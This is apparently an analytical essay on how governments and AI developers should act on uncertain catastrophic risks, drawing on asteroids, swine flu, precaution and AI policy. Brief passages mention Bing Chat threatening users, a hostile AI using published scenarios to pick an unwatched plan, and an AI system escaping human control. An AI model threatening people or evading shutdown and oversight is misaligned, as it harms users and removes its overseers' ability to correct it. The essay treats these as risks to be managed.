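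The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this calculation leaves out half of the evidence. Survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because most people live on planets where eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out over a long record.

A larger version of the example makes this easier to see. Take a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, and a million safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. As before, people survive one eruption in ten. After 11 periods:

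| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets where people survive | About 1,400 | About 391,000 |
| Of those, planets with exactly one past eruption | About 540 | About 38,600 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on a dangerous planet are more likely than those on a safer planet to find exactly one eruption in their records (39% against 10%). But dangerous planets have so few survivors that a person who finds one eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. The observed rate of 1 in 11 is therefore a good guide.

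The table assumes that all the planets exist. If there is only one Earth, the answer depends partly on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geological record and would be alive whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could use the record in the ordinary way, and Thomas seems right that our evidence is not relevantly different.

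The dispute also affects the collider reviews. The main flaw Ord and colleagues report in the Long Island safety case is that it ignored the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running, and produced a new estimate. If Thomas is right, the original reasoning was sound on this point and the correction was unnecessary. Either way, capable people made a mistake about a possible end of the world, so the broader warning about flawed arguments still holds.

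The anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only observe histories they survived, matters much less for new technologies than for volcanoes. Even without that bias, a few years of safe experience with powerful AI would be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can put a probability on a disaster before thinking of it. They sort possible disasters into those observed, those imagined, and those known to "God alone". They want governments or companies to move disasters from the third group to the second by having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

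The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In its 2024 request for data, it required insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

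In the process that Carpenter and colleagues propose, each round goes as follows:

1. An agency writes a scenario, with enough detail to show which decisions could have prevented the disaster.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines their figures with the losses from events that have really happened, and publishes the result.
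4. The agency writes a new scenario and starts again.

The expected yearly loss from a disaster is its frequency λ multiplied by its average cost ξ. Suppose an analyst who does no organised speculation has a probability π of noticing an imagined disaster anyway. Compared with the underwriters' figure, that analyst's average error is:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

For example, a disaster that costs $50 billion and happens once a century has an expected cost of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would, on average, underestimate the yearly loss by $400 million. Carpenter and colleagues also show that such analysts underestimate how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds if other people gradually get better at spotting the dangers themselves.

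The mathematical result is weaker than it looks, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. If the underwriters are wildly wrong, an analyst who ignores them could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues add random errors to the model, but assume that these average out to zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they agree that if frightened underwriters exaggerate a disaster, people who never took part might judge better. They hope that separating the storytellers from the underwriters will keep the underwriters sceptical.

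The Atlanta exercise doesn't test the hardest part of the proposal either. Insurers in the exercise mainly estimate losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, not the chance of an attack. A detailed scenario also makes that chance harder to state, because a bomb at that corner at that hour is almost impossible. Underwriters would need the probability of all roughly similar attacks, which raises the comparison-class problem again, since somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

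The model also treats disasters as independent, although attacks often come in clusters after somebody discovers a new method. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that scenario writers will tend to imagine events like those they already know. Published scenarios could give attackers ideas, or in principle help a hostile AI system choose a plan that nobody was watching for. The paper reports no trial of the full process, so its value for AI is still a hypothesis. Asking only for estimates of losses would be an easy way to start, and could show a government which disasters it couldn't withstand.

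### Harms that nobody has imagined

Some harms will not appear in any scenario, and Carpenter and colleagues leave these out of their estimates. Statisticians can partly measure what is missing with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before, which is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a database holds 1,000 AI incidents and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 4%.

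The method can't show how bad the new incident would be, and it assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. A new generation of models could suddenly make that assumption false. The estimate also depends on how finely the database's editors divide incidents into kinds.

Forecasters can at least avoid giving a probability of zero to harms they haven't thought of. When they list the ways a technology might cause harm, they can reserve a few percentage points for "something else". The exact number will be arbitrary, but it can be revised later, whereas under the normal rules of probability no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at zero.

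Rough probabilities are often still useful for dangers that people can describe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* launch, and argues that experts' imprecise, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is a choice. But experts can't give even a rough probability for a specific harm that none of them has thought of. A government therefore can't rank that harm in a risk register, set an insurance premium for it or calculate how much to spend on preventing it.

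Some preparations help whatever the cause of a disaster. Hospitals can keep spare beds, and companies can keep backups and practise disconnecting their systems. Routine measurement can also reveal unexpected threats. British scientists began measuring ozone over Antarctica in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons were harmful, and in 1985 their readings revealed a hole that nobody had predicted. Officials can often justify such measures by the known dangers alone. If a hospital's backup generator is worth its price for storms, any protection it gives against an unimagined disaster costs nothing extra. Officials can't use probability to decide how much more protection to buy, but some decision rules don't require it.

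## When should a government act before there is evidence of harm?

Suppose a new technology could cause a disaster costing £1,000 billion, and a ministry is considering safety rules that would cost £5 billion and prevent 60% of the damage. On the simplest comparison, the rules are worth having if:

probability × loss × share prevented > cost

The break-even probability is 5 / (1,000 × 0.6), or about 0.8%. Officials don't need an exact probability, because they only have to decide whether it is above or below 0.8%. If experts' estimates run from 3% to 30%, all of them are above it, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Disagreement matters when some estimates are above 0.8% and others are below. For an AI catastrophe in the next year, Laplace's rule gave 1.4%, and a different starting assumption gave 0.7%. With these costs, whether the rules went ahead would depend on which formula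 officials used.

At the break-even probability, the disaster would happen in about 1 case out of 120. A government that acts whenever the comparison favours acting will therefore raise many false alarms, so a single false alarm is poor evidence that it judged badly.

The harm from regulating early can be as uncertain as the danger, because it includes whatever people lose by going without the technology. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against regulation, objects that people who say "better safe than sorry" assume overregulation does little or no harm. For example, people can die because a rule delays a useful medicine, and nobody counts those deaths. Comparing the harm from regulation with the expected damage from the technology also treats one disaster of £1,000 billion as no worse than ten of £100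 billion, although a country could recover from each of the smaller disasters and learn from it.

### What a government gains by waiting

The ministry could also wait for better evidence. Suppose the danger has a 2% chance of being real, and scientists could find out within a year whether it is. By waiting, the ministry would pay for the rules only if the danger turned out to be real.

| Choice | Expected benefit (£ billion) | Expected cost | Net gain |
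|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Wait, and the rules work just as well next year | 12 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| Wait, but the rules then prevent only 30% of the damage | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Wait, but the research misses half of real dangers | 6 | 0.05 | 5.95 |

Waiting to regulate is clearly best if the research is reliable and nothing gets worse in the meantime. If the research is perfect, waiting is still better even if the situation does get worse, as long as rules adopted next year would prevent at least 36% of the damage. Waiting has no benefit if nobody does the research.

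Some choices are also harder to reverse than others. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government that could either develop a wild area or preserve it. Development would destroy the wilderness permanently, but a government that waited could still develop later, when it knew more about what the wilderness was worth. They showed that a small expected gain is therefore not enough to justify developing now, even for a government that is indifferent to risk. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

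A developer can't recall copies of an AI model's weights once it has published them. Waiting keeps the option to publish later, which favours a short delay when a model might be dangerous. But delay can also do harm. When the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, more than 80 security leaders protested that this took tools away from defenders, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

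Regulation can be hard to reverse too. Companies organise themselves around a rule, and some come to like it because it keeps out competitors. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports rules that expire or that officials can easily loosen, as the NIH loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties rely on the precautionary principle instead of estimating the probability of harm. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments adopted a weak form of the principle. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone disagrees, since governments rarely have full certainty about anything. But the weak form doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how much to spend.

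Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, whoever wants to do something new must first show that it is safe. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 came close to this when they put the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. American drug law has worked in a similar way since 1938. *Precaution*, a taxonomy, sorts the many versions in between by how they treat scientific uncertainty, the role of scientific knowledge, and management.

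The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a government following the strong form of the precautionary principle would have to reject every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks, usually new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a case that fits his objection well. Manufacturers cure bacon and ham with nitrites, partly to stop the growth of bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites also form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. The strong form of the precautionary principle would have ruled out both keeping nitrites and banning them. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead cut the permitted amount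 and required an additive, such as a form of vitamin C, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the department starting its monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the chemicals. Officials found this solution by comparing the two risks, which the strong form gives them no way to do.

Critics also say that precaution stifles innovation. Todt and Lujan (2014) accept that it can hurt particular technologies or change the course of research, but dispute that it generally reduces innovation.

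Some defenders have replied to Sunstein with a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes, and he has proposed one himself. Such a principle usually relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the ministry's case, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the rules and 405 with them (the remaining 40% of the damage plus the cost of the rules). Maximin therefore favours the rules, and would do so until they cost 600. This limit is 120 times what the first comparison would justify at a probability of 0.8%, and it would be the same if the probability were one in a trillion.

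In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the gamble, and face a realistic possibility of an outcome they could not accept. In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues similarly reserved precaution for harm that could spread without limit and end in ruin.

These versions avoid the most serious part of Sunstein's objection, but deciding what counts as realistic still requires a rough judgement of probability. Mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions well because people would lose little by never making them. AI fits less well, since many people expect it to cure diseases and make them richer, and some think going without it could be catastrophic too.

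### How often do precautions turn out to be false alarms?

If past governments had mostly acted against imaginary dangers, that would be a reason to demand more evidence. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such cases in the writings of people who complain about overregulation. They collected 88 cases and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists had later become at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist.

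| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were saccharin, a crop disease, food irradiation and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Saccharin causes cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

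The numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers labelled many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Their list of real risks does include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators generally consider safe. An article from Cambridge Network criticises the definition for leaving out alarms that never led to regulation, such as the MMR scare, which still caused harm because many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and proved harmless, the total would rise from four to 36.

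Even if the 88 cases were sorted perfectly, they would not give the rate of false alarms, because they are the cases that critics chose to complain about. The study mainly measures how often those critics were right.

There are also well-documented missed threats. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there. Researchers choose such cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often governments miss threats either. Hansen and Tickner think governments can usually correct a false alarm sooner than a missed threat. That seems plausible, but one of their own four cases is a counterexample. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no other irradiated foods until the 1980s.

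### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu that resembled the virus of 1918. One died, and tests suggested that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. Every new strain known to scientists had caused a major epidemic. In March, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. President Ford agreed, and Congress provided about $135 million.

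The ministry's comparison can be applied here with real figures. Flu pandemics cost the United States an estimated $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If vaccination would have prevented half of such losses, the campaign was worth its price if the probability of a pandemic was at least about 4% for one like 1957's, or 7% for one like 1968's. The campaign was therefore a reasonable bet given what scientists knew in March.

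The need to make the vaccine quickly was clearer than the need to inject people straight away. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have restarted for several months. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The government could then have put off injections, which can't be undone, and thrown away the doses if they weren't needed. But Sencer thought distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the huge outbreaks began.

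Before the injections started in October, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and the four who fell ill had only minor symptoms. The campaign went ahead and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but no pandemic came. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the government stopped the campaign.

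*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the added risk at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which would mean about 450 extra cases. UPI (2009) reports that about 500 people are believed to have developed the disease after vaccination. In a real pandemic, this risk would have been tiny compared with the benefit. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settling them probably cost about as much as the federal government had spent on the campaign.

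UPI also reports that historians think the episode left a lasting backlash against mass vaccination. This damage is hard to measure, but if a government loses trust over a false alarm, people may be less willing to listen to its next warning. Officials may also be less willing to give one after seeing a dismissal like Sencer's, by the new health secretary in February 1977.

Sencer and Millar still argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little. They are defending their own decision, but they concede that starting the injections on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question. Their new surveillance system also detected the side effect quickly enough to limit the harm.

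### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of very expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes him as also saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

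Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence stops governments from gathering the evidence they ask for. Companies decide what to reveal about their models. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry funding. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

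Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, by their count the EU had fully adopted nine in February 2025, and Britain and the United States one each.

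Casper and colleagues expect the burden on companies to be light, since the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Opponents fear that the information companies disclose will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer to the objection about disclosure, but their argument about cost is less convincing, because the same duties can be expensive for small companies.

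Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers started from nearly the opposite position, that policies that demand a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. They too want governments to speed up the supply of evidence, through measures such as testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm, and legal protection for outside researchers who examine models. Casper and colleagues had complained that the group's original milestones were too vague and that five of its members had business interests the article did not disclose.

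One of the 17, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has argued separately with Sayash Kapoor that probabilities of disaster from advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to pay for security testing in hospitals and schools, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

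They don't rule out precaution, but they want stronger grounds for it when the harm is only anticipated, when the burden falls on people who would not cause the harm, or when the government bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite past American efforts to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

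### What they agree on and what divides them

All of these people have supported some form of disclosure, testing or reporting.

| | Worth doing now | Needs stronger grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Registration, risk assessments, incident reports | Limits on what developers can do |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring | Policies that demand a heavy commitment |
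| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stronger defences, transparency, auditing | Licensing, and bans on releasing models |
| Newsom | Published safety plans and incident reports, under SB 53 | The wider duties in SB 1047 |
| Lofgren | A bill on reporting AI flaws | Rules against harm that nobody has observed |

They disagree more about restrictions, and much of that disagreement is about facts, such as how much time a restriction gives defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor note that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, and conclude that governments should put their effort into defences. Someone who favours restrictions could accept that estimate and reply that defenders need those months. So far, defenders have been slow. According to Transformer, by late May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws that its models had helped find in open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers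 had patched 97 of them.

Another consideration is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Narayanan and Kapoor note that, for years, automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited most because they knew their own systems better. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that attackers had the advantage for a while when the first internet worms appeared, and they expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk this time.

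People also disagree about how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of its economic effects to arrive slowly, though they accept that attackers needn't wait for businesses to reorganise. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that anticipating harm makes most sense when progress is rapid, the gap between discovery and wide use may be short, outcomes vary enormously, and people can still influence them. It treats AI as meeting all four, partly because a company can send a new model to billions of users in a software update.

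The most important disagreement is probably about whether society could recover from a first failure. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack and be better prepared for the next one. Resilience is much less attractive if the first failure could be an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. For pandemics, Narayanan and Kapoor propose blocking the later steps in making a pathogen, such as buying DNA and equipment. That would help, but it depends on the government acting in time, and they describe the American government as bad at this sort of work.

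The events of 2026 have narrowed the argument but not settled it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders more time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls on models may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

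Some people who feared heavy regulation have also changed their views. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, thought models like Mythos could not be released to the public as soon as they were ready. It welcomes the end of denial among policymakers but warns that they may now panic and overreact.

Lofgren has focused on harm with known victims. In January, Lofgren (2026) told a House hearing about the thousands of sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. In June she welcomed a committee's approval of ten AI bills, including one on reporting flaws. Newsom had signed SB 53 in September 2025, so California's reporting duties were already in force when the year's incidents began.

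The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, follows the approach Casper and Bommasani share. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors and let federal evaluators ask companies for their internal measurements. Lawmakers could vote for it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, but they would still have to decide what to do if the measurements were alarming.

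## How can a warning be turned into action?

An alarming measurement has no effect until someone with the power to act decides to use it. Before many disasters, someone with that power received a correct warning and did not act on it.

### Why officials ignore correct warnings

For their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House in 2001, and R. P. Eddy studied experts who foresaw disasters but failed to persuade anyone. To explain these failures, they examined the warning, the person who gave it, the officials who received it and the critics who disputed it.

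Sometimes a warning goes unheeded because nobody is responsible for acting on it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that a suspicious number of people were training at flight schools in Arizona. The headquarters managers he wrote to did not see his memo until after the attacks of 11 September. The government also had intelligence that two known al-Qaeda members had entered the country. Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, recalls these signs in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She argues that nobody assembled them into a picture compelling enough to prompt action.

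The messenger may also lack standing. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, told American regulators several times from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible. Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock market, while Markopolos worked for a competitor. The fraud lasted until Madoff confessed in 2008.

The Fukushima nuclear plant shows two more obstacles. In 2008 engineers at the company that owned it calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. A sea wall would have cost a lot immediately to prevent a flood that might not come for centuries, and managers asked for more research instead. The following year a geologist, Yukinobu Okamura, told a government panel that a huge tsunami had struck that coast in 869, but nobody alive had seen anything like it. People struggle to take any unprecedented threat seriously because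 it has never happened in their experience, a difficulty Clarke and Eddy call "initial occurrence syndrome".

Clarke and Eddy picked experts who turned out to be right, so officials can't learn from their cases how to tell a correct warning from the many wrong ones.

In *Warning about War*, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto compare how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations handled warnings about conflicts, including the Rwandan genocide of 1994. They question the usual explanation for why warnings go unheeded, that leaders lack the will to act, and treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. It can fail because the recipient doesn't notice it, doesn't believe it or ranks other business above it. Much depends on the relationship between the person giving the warning and the recipient. Meyer and colleagues also caution that warnings look clearer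 in hindsight.

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described preparations to exterminate Tutsis. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons. His superiors read the cable and forbade the raid, partly because 18 American soldiers had died in a failed operation in Somalia three months earlier. A clearer cable might not have helped, because they objected to the risk of acting.

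Officials can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance what they will do.

### What happens when an asteroid might hit the Earth

In 2017 the world's space agencies agreed on three triggers for acting on asteroid threats. SMPAG, the group in which the agencies plan missions to deflect asteroids, sets them out in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories, issues the warnings.

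| Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any | IAWN warns governments |
| Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years | Countries start preparing on the ground |
| Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years | Space agencies start planning a mission |

The agencies chose a 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. The threshold for preparations on the ground is higher because planners need to know roughly where the asteroid would land.

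On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. A month later, three centres that had each calculated its orbit independently agreed that its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes the response. NASA alerted its own leaders and other American agencies on 28 January. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first formal notice outside an exercise on 29 January, and a UN office passed it to member states the next day.

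When the estimated chance of an asteroid impact reached 1%, wildfires had destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and a new administration that didn't know the procedures had just taken office. But the staff had written instructions on whom to tell and when, so nobody had to argue about whether the risk was worth mentioning.

The probability then rose to 3.1% on 18 February, which was normal, though it sounded ominous. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.3%. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2.5%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Once the shrinking line no longer includes the Earth,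 the chance drops to almost nothing.

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) had told governments in advance that the probability of impact could climb to a few tens of per cent but would more likely fall below 1%. By 23 February it had fallen to 0.004%, and the next day IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert.

The asteroid also met the conditions for planning a mission, but the space agencies decided to wait. More observations were due before it faded from view in the spring, and Borzych reports that the agencies expected to lose little time. They could wait because the thresholds are recommendations. The decision was sensible, but it shows that people can choose not to act even when a trigger has been met.

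If the estimates are well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% estimated chance of hitting Earth will miss. The system can tolerate this many false alarms because each notice takes few resources. Two new observatories alone should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing observatories do. Notices will therefore probably become more common, and governments may start to ignore them.

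Astronomers also have two advantages over AI testers. The three centres use the same physics and mostly the same observations, and their first estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of one another. AI experts disagreed far more in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Astronomers also lose nothing by reporting bad news, whereas an AI company that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a product.

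### Deadlines for a machine nobody has built

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online communication. Although nobody could say when such a machine would exist, the American government eventually set a timetable for replacing that encryption.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The standards agency NIST asks cryptographers for methods that quantum computers can't break |
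| 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards, and proposes discouraging common older methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035 |
| 2027 | The National Security Agency's deadline for most new equipment in national security systems to use the new methods, from 1 January |

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple reason for starting so early. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. A government is already too late if:

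x + y > z

The secrecy period matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a computer exists that can break the encryption. If secrets must last ten years and replacing the encryption takes eight, work has to begin 18 years before that computer exists, which means 2022 for a computer built in 2040. Officials still need a rough idea of when it will arrive, but they know the secrecy period and the replacement time much better, and those two numbers can be enough to justify starting.

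The early start also left time to find mistakes. NIST accepted 69 proposals as complete and invited cryptographers worldwide to attack them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a method that had survived several rounds of review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If the government had waited for a working quantum computer, it might have had to choose a replacement before anybody found that flaw.

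This warning avoided most of the obstacles that Clarke and Eddy describe. Anyone with the training could check Shor's proof, so it didn't matter who delivered the message. NIST was responsible for finding a remedy, and agencies could spread the cost over many years. In 2024 the White House estimated that cost at about $7.1 billion for civilian agencies between 2025 and 2035. A deadline like this requires a known remedy, which nobody has for an AI system that escapes human control. But a deadline could work for hospitals and water companies that need to replace old software before AI makes it easier to attack.

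### The EU's computing threshold

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A developer can estimate the total number of calculations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is well over the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

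This makes computing power a convenient trigger, because regulators learn of a model early and there is little room for argument. But it measures the size of the training run instead of the danger, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training. It is also not obvious where to set the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reporting at 10²⁶, ten times higher, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

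European lawmakers therefore let the Commission change the threshold, or add other measures of ability, without a new law. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments vote, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than amending the Act, though developers may release several models before a change takes effect.

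### What developers promise to do

Developers' own triggers are based on what a model can do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a company promising to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must be able to stop determined users from getting that help and keep terrorists from stealing the model.

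Karnofsky hoped this would appeal both to people who expect such a model soon and to people who think it will never exist, since the sceptics would expect to pay for little more than tests. Because tests are imprecise, he suggested starting the safeguards when a model gets close to the dangerous level.

Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. In May 2025 it led the company to activate stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although the company wasn't certain that its model had reached the policy's threshold. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low.

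Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people. It added that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

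Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay a very powerful model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July.

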